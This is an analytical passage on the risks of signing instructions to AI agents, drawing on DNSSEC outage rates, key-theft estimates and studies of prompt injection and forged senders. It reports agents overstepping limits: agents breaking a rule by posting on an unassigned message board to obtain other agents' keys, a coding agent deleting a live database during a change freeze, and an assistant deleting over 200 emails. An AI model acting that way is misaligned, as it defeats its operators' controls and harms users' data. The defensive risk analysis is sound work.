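Signed instructions have no operating record of their own, so an estimate has to borrow rates from older systems and fill the gaps with guesses. A single failure rate would hide too much, because four different things can go wrong for the company with the invoice agent:

1. The software rejects an honest order, and a supplier waits for its money.
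2. The software accepts a forged order, for example one signed with a stolen key.
3. The software accepts an honest message that contains hostile text, such as the supplier's signed PDF with the white line in it.
4. Somebody switches verification off, and the agent accepts everything.

Below, an input is *measured* if somebody counted it in a working system or a test, *inferred* if it is based on a measurement from a different setting, and *assumed* if it is only a plausible number.

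### Honest orders rejected

DENIC has signed .de since 2011, according to DENIC's *Analysis of the DNS outage on 5 May 2026* (2026), and the only known failure lasted about three hours. Both figures are measured. They give

3 hours / 15 years = 0.2 hours a year.

IANIX's list of DNSSEC failures, which runs to December 2025, has no earlier entry for .de. It has one for DENIC's website, in October 2018. The list isn't complete, so .de may have had an earlier fault.

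Suppose a payment run needs valid signatures from 40 suppliers, each with its own issuer, and stops if any of them can't be verified. If all 40 issuers fail independently at DENIC's rate, the run is blocked for

40 × 0.2 = 8 hours a year,

spread over two or three separate failures. The 40 is assumed, and applying DENIC's rate to suppliers is an inference.

A single failure in 15 years is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in about 600 years to one in less than three, so the 8 hours could be anywhere from 12 minutes to 45 hours. The risk may also depend more on how often the system is replaced than on how many years it runs. DENIC has introduced three generations of its signing system since 2011, and the failure came within weeks of the third one's launch. If new systems cause most failures, a supplier that changes its software every year will fail much more often than DENIC.

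Eight hours is probably a minimum, since few suppliers run their keys as carefully as a national registry. Even some national registries do worse, and New Zealand's had a 13-hour failure in 2023. Spread over 15 years, that is about 0.9 hours a year, and 40 such issuers would block the run for about 35 hours a year.

Slow repairs would matter even more. IANIX gives the median length of a DNSSEC outage as eight days. If the suppliers failed as rarely as DENIC but took eight days to recover, the run would be blocked for about 500 hours a year. That estimate is too pessimistic for suppliers who notice when they aren't paid, because they would recover faster. But the median doesn't show how long the worst outages last, and IANIX lists one .gov domain as broken for 3,116 days.

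The 40 issuers are also unlikely to fail independently. In January 2016, IANIX recorded failures at ten company-owned domains, including .toyota, .honda and .epson, and in March 2016 at 48 address zones run by APNIC. The ten companies probably shared an operator, though IANIX doesn't say so. If the suppliers use only *g* separate signing services, and each service is as reliable as DENIC, the run is blocked for about 0.2 × *g* hours a year. With one shared service, it is blocked for 0.2 hours instead of 8. Sharing reduces the total time lost, but when the shared service fails, every supplier fails at once, along with the service's other customers. The company may not know what *g* is, because suppliers with different issuers can depend on the same cloud or software library.

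The company can avoid most of this delay if its software handles each invoice separately, so that a broken issuer holds up one supplier and the other 39 get paid. The company's own orders depend on a single chain of keys, from its root key to its managers. If we assume the IT department breaks that chain once a year for three hours, managers' orders would fail during those three hours.

Policy rules would probably block more legitimate requests than outages would. Eight hours of outages is 0.09% of a year. In tests on ten sets of artificial requests, Ali and colleagues' policy layer refused an average of 4.3% of legitimate requests, nearly 50 times that share. A real company's rules could be better or worse, but outages would be the main problem only if the rules were far better.

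### Forged orders accepted

Within the company, someone without a key should not be able to forge a signed instruction. The estimate therefore depends on how often keys are stolen and certificates are wrongly issued, and there is no good rate for either. The public record of wrongly issued certificates covers incidents at web CAs, and nobody seems to have counted thefts of managers' signing keys.

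This estimate assumes the company has 500 keys and that one is stolen per 1,000 key-years, or one every two years on average. With 24-hour credentials, two days to notice the theft and a cap of 20 payments an hour, the exposure formula for stolen keys gives at most 1,440 forged orders per theft, or an average of at most 720 a year. If the company takes 12 days to notice, as DigiCert did with its second infected computer, the yearly figure rises to 3,120. The assumed theft rate matters just as much and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

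An independent check on the sender's machine can catch attacks that a credential check misses. In a further test, Ali and colleagues made bad credentials and tampered machines occur independently of each other. Of 92 such attacks that satisfied the policy rules, the credential check caught 61, the machine check caught 58, and the two together caught all 92. Ali and colleagues point out that a stolen signing key would pass the credential check, but a thief who signs from another computer might still fail the machine check.

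On the open web, the main problem is missing checks. If page signing reached the same coverage as DNSSEC, about 3%, around 97% of forgeries would never reach a verifier that could reject them.

### Hostile text inside honest messages

Let *a* be the share of attack attempts that rely on a forged instruction, and let *k* now stand for coverage, the share of those forgeries that a verifier rejects. Signatures do nothing against hostile text in an honest message, so the share of attempts they leave unstopped is

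1 − *ak*.

With *k* = 0.9, which would be good coverage, signing fails to stop 91% of attempts if *a* = 0.1, but only 19% if *a* = 0.9. The case for signing therefore depends heavily on *a*, which no source measures directly.

The best incident data come from Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They collected reports from January 2025 to October 2026 of agents causing harm or serving an attacker, and found 199 they could check in which the incident resulted from an agent's decision. In 82 incidents, the agent followed an instruction from an untrusted source, such as a web page, email or document. In 21, a tool or package was malicious or had changed after somebody approved it.

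Wang and colleagues have no category for forged senders. An email with a false sender and a genuine email with a planted line would both count among the 82 untrusted instructions. A rough estimate can treat all 21 bad components as forgeries and none of the 82 untrusted instructions. Then *a* = 21/103, or about 0.2, and signing with *k* = 0.9 leaves 82% of attempts unstopped. The true figure could be higher or lower, because some of the 82 instructions probably involved forged senders, while many bad components would have had valid signatures. *aiAuthZ* (2026) mentions a package called postmark-mcp that had 15 clean releases before its publisher added code to steal email in the sixteenth, which would also have passed a signature check.

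*aiAuthZ* also describes 11 case studies of agents misbehaving, at least one of which involved a false identity. In that case, according to *Caging the Agents* (2026), the attacker changed a display name, approached the agent through a different channel and took it over completely. A signature check would have stopped this, because changing a display name doesn't give an attacker the sender's signing key. One case in 11 is close to *a* = 0.1, but the cases weren't chosen to represent attacks in general.

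Web crawls cover only public pages, so they can find planted instructions but not a forged message to a company's agent. This means *a* is zero in crawl data by design. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet servers, and found about 15,400 planted instructions. The site's own operator had placed 79.9% of them. If those operators had signed their pages, all the signatures would have verified. The same is true of the malicious sites in Unit 42's March 2026 study, *Fooling AI Agents*, including two that told agents to send $5,000 to the attacker's account. Google's scan of two to three billion pages a month has the same limit, and according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, it also skips social media.

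Research on security holes has a similar bias. *ACaM* (2026), which describes a scanner for agent software, reports that indirect injection is by far the most common confirmed weakness. That shows where agents are vulnerable, not how often they are attacked. Researchers also have little reason to publish a demonstration that an agent with no sender check accepts messages from a false sender. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites evidence that attackers still mostly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and compromised software suppliers, because these are cheaper. Phishing often relies on a forged sender, which would raise *a*, but stolen credentials and compromised suppliers can let attackers send messages with valid signatures.

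A value of *a* between 0.1 and 0.3 seems reasonable for now, but *a* would fall once companies began to sign, because attackers whose forged orders kept failing would try planted text instead. Signing would then stop a smaller share of the remaining attempts.

Counting attempts also treats all attacks as equally dangerous, which may undersell signatures. In one benchmark, Luo and colleagues found that a relay that rewrote the model's tool calls misdirected agents in 89.1% of tasks, compared with 42.6% for prompt injection. If *f* and *p* are the success rates of forged orders and planted text, the share of successful attacks that would remain after signing is

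[*a*(1 − *k*)*f* + (1 − *a*)*p*] / [*af* + (1 − *a*)*p*].

With *a* = 0.1, *k* = 0.9 and Luo and colleagues' two rates, 83% of successful attacks and 91% of attempts remain. The share of successful attacks remaining would be much lower if the model were much better at ignoring planted text. The 13 models tested by Khodayari and colleagues obeyed it in only 81 of 5,200 tests, or 1.6%. With *p* = 0.016, about 22% of successful attacks remain, because most of the successes had been forgeries. The 22% is only illustrative, because its two success rates come from very different tests, and Khodayari and colleagues only asked models to summarise web pages. Still, it suggests that signing becomes more valuable as models get better at resisting injection.

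A rule that lets only the user's request authorise an action would make a bigger difference than better coverage. Ali and colleagues' gateway worked roughly this way and blocked 88.9% of the injected actions they replayed through it. If the company adds such a rule and applies it to signed requests, with *a* = 0.1 and *k* = 0.9, the share of attempts left unstopped falls from 91% to

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111 ≈ 11%.

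Raising *k* from 0.9 to 1 without the rule would reduce it only to 90%. The result depends on the type of task. The gateway blocked 143 of 144 attacks in banking tasks, which would leave about 2% of attempts unstopped. In travel tasks it blocked only 79 of 120, which would leave about 32%, because attackers wanted things like a hotel review or a calendar entry, which had no suspicious destination.

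### Verification switched off

Large operators seem willing to switch verification off. Neuteboom and colleagues say resolver operators across the internet bypassed it within an hour during the .de outage. How long the check stays off matters more. Cloudflare kept its bypass for .al until the day after names worked again (Cloudflare, 2026), and the Internet Society recorded a lapse in signing in Kenya that lasted about six months.

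Suppose every outage leads to a bypass that normally lasts three hours, but that after a share *u* of outages nobody restores the check for six months (4,380 hours). With *F* outages a year, the expected time without verification is

*F*[(1 − *u*) × 3 + *u* × 4,380] hours a year.

For the 40 suppliers, *F* is about 2.7. If staff always restore the check on time, the agent accepts unverified messages from one supplier or another for 8 hours a year. If we assume they forget after one outage in ten, the total rises to about 1,200 hours, counting each supplier separately. For the company's own chain, with one outage a year, it rises from 3 hours to about 440. Even if staff forgot only once in 100 outages, forgotten bypasses would account for most of the unverified time. Making bypasses expire automatically would therefore reduce that time more than preventing a few outages.

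### A company and the open web

The first column of the table below covers orders between the company's own managers and agents. The open-web column assumes that the agent reads public pages and depends on 40 outside signers, and that signing is about as widespread as DNSSEC is today.

| Outcome | Closed company | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Honest orders or pages rejected | About 3 hours of outage a year, plus perhaps 4% of requests refused by policy | At least 8 hours a year; over 90% of honest pages if the agent insists on signatures |
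| Forged orders or pages accepted | None without a key; about 720 orders a year from stolen keys, in the worst case | About 97% of forgeries |
| Hostile text in honest messages | Signatures stop none; 91% of all attempts remain, or about 11% with a permission rule | Signatures stop none; nearly all attempts remain |
| Verification switched off | 3 to 440 hours a year | 8 to 1,200 hours a year, across 40 signers |

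These shares don't show how often an agent on the open web would obey hostile text, because that also depends on how often it encounters such text. In the main crawl, Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. An agent that read a million pages a year would encounter about eight, and if it obeyed 1.6% of them, it would obey one every eight years. Most would do little damage, since many are just requests for nonsense or demands that scrapers go away. Only 13 of the 15,400 instructions were attempts to extract data. But Khodayari and colleagues searched for known phrases and so missed unusual wordings. An attacker after money would also plant text on pages that payment agents are likely to read, so a company whose agents do a lot of shopping should expect a much higher rate.

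Some inputs affect the results far more than others:

| Result | Input that changes it most | Status of the input | If the input changes | The result changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outages, 40 signers | Length of each failure | Inferred from .de | From 3 hours to 8 days | From 8 to about 500 hours a year |
| Forged orders, company | Rate of key theft | Assumed | From 1 to 10 per 1,000 key-years | From 720 to 7,200 a year |
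| Attempts unstopped, company | Share relying on forgery, *a* | Inferred, very uncertain | From 0.1 to 0.9 | From 91% to 19% |
| Attempts unstopped, open web with *a* = 0.9 | Coverage, *k* | Inferred from DNSSEC | From 0.03 to 0.9 | From 97% to 19% |
| Unverified time, 40 signers | Share of bypasses left on | Assumed | From none to 1 in 10 | From 8 to about 1,200 hours a year |

Even perfect signatures would have prevented few of the recorded incidents in which agents did real harm. Of Wang and colleagues' 199 incidents, 72 did real damage outside tests and demonstrations, and 62 of those had no attacker. In one, a coding agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. In another, an assistant lost track of its user's instructions and deleted more than 200 emails. The users' instructions were genuine, so signatures on them would have passed verification. If all ten remaining incidents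 had relied on forged instructions, perfect signing would have prevented 14% of the 72. Attacks may be underrepresented, because a victim of theft has less reason to publicise it than a developer with an entertaining story about a deleted database. Even so, the 14% is a reason not to expect signing to make agents safe in general.

### Where agents differ from older systems

Agents can do more damage before anyone reacts. *aiAuthZ* cites a case in which people and programs downloaded sabotaged versions of LiteLLM, a package for connecting to models, about 47,000 times in three hours. The .de outage lasted about as long but only inconvenienced most people. Agents may also make an outage worse by repeating failed requests. Neuteboom and colleagues saw a large rise in queries during the .de outage because ordinary software often retries three or more times. An agent trying to finish a task might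 retry hundreds of times.

Delegation adds places for an instruction to fail. If each link in a chain verifies 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of 20 agents works about 98% of the time. Policy checks could be a bigger problem for long chains. In Ali and colleagues' main set of requests, the policy layer refused 26 legitimate requests, 20 of which were delegated and fell below its minimum level of trust.

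Agents also need many more keys, though the effect on risk is less obvious. Suppose an issuer makes one serious mistake per million certificates. A company with 500 yearly certificates would expect one bad certificate in 2,000 years. If it replaced them every hour, it would issue 4.4 million certificates a year and expect four or five of them to be bad. Each bad hourly certificate lasts only an hour, so on average the company is exposed for 4.4 hours a year under either policy. For a website, the two policies might be about equally risky. But a payment agent can empty an account in minutes, so four or five short exposures a year are much worse than one long one every 2,000 years. The company would need spending limits that work within the hour.

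A less familiar risk is that an agent may look for a way around a missing key. Wang and colleagues rebuilt part of an incident from July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents had used an unapproved message board and then attacked the company Hugging Face. They gave 70 agents separate tasks and told half of them that their decryption key had gone to another agent by mistake. A configuration file listed a message board that nobody had assigned to them. Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 posted a request for it, the earliest 62 seconds after the run began. In another run, 39 of 50 did so despite a rule against messaging other workers. No agent received its key, because the agents holding the keys never opened the board. A DNS resolver that can't verify a signature returns an error and stops, but an agent in the same position might ask another agent to sign for it. The software should therefore keep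 private keys where no model can read or use them freely.

Agents also have advantages, mainly that a company's signing system can be small. DENIC updates .de in pieces because the zone is so large, and it has no complete file of each version to check. A company with 500 keys can verify its whole list in under a second and refuse to publish a version that fails. It can also connect its monitors to that publishing step, so the system returns to the last good version even if staff mishandle the alert, as DENIC's staff did. If an automatic rollback cut every failure from three hours to ten minutes, failures among the 40 signers would block the payment run for about 27 minutes a year instead of 8 hours.

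Operators also learn from experience. IANIX lists roughly 220 failures at top-level domains. Nearly 200 of them date from before 2021, about 18 a year, and there have been four or five a year since. Some of the drop may come from less thorough record-keeping, but individual registries show the same pattern. Belgium's .be and France's .fr each had three failures between September 2010 and March 2011. Since then, IANIX lists none for .fr and one for .be, which affected 1,410 domains. A new signing scheme could copy the tests, staged changes and spare keys that these registries adopted late. But it would have new code and inexperienced operators, so its failure rate in the first year might be closer to Belgium's in 2010 than to DENIC's average over 15 years.

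DNSSEC's recorded failures are mostly accidents. The biggest reason to distrust its rates as a guide to agents is that few criminals have had much to gain from forging a signed DNS answer, partly because web certificates would stop many of the attacks that follow. A signature that releases $80,000 gives them a much better reason to look for mistakes. The outage figures may carry over fairly well to agents, since staff make mistakes whether or not anyone is attacking, but the older systems' low rates of successful forgery probably won't.

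A company can replace some of these borrowed numbers with its own by having its software check every signature for a few months and log the results without blocking anything. If 3,000 genuine orders all verified, the true rate of false rejections would probably be below 0.1%. The log would also show how many orders arrive unsigned and how long staff take to repair a broken chain. It would provide little evidence about key theft. It would also reveal little about attacks on the check itself, because attackers would have no reason yet to probe a check that doesn't block them.
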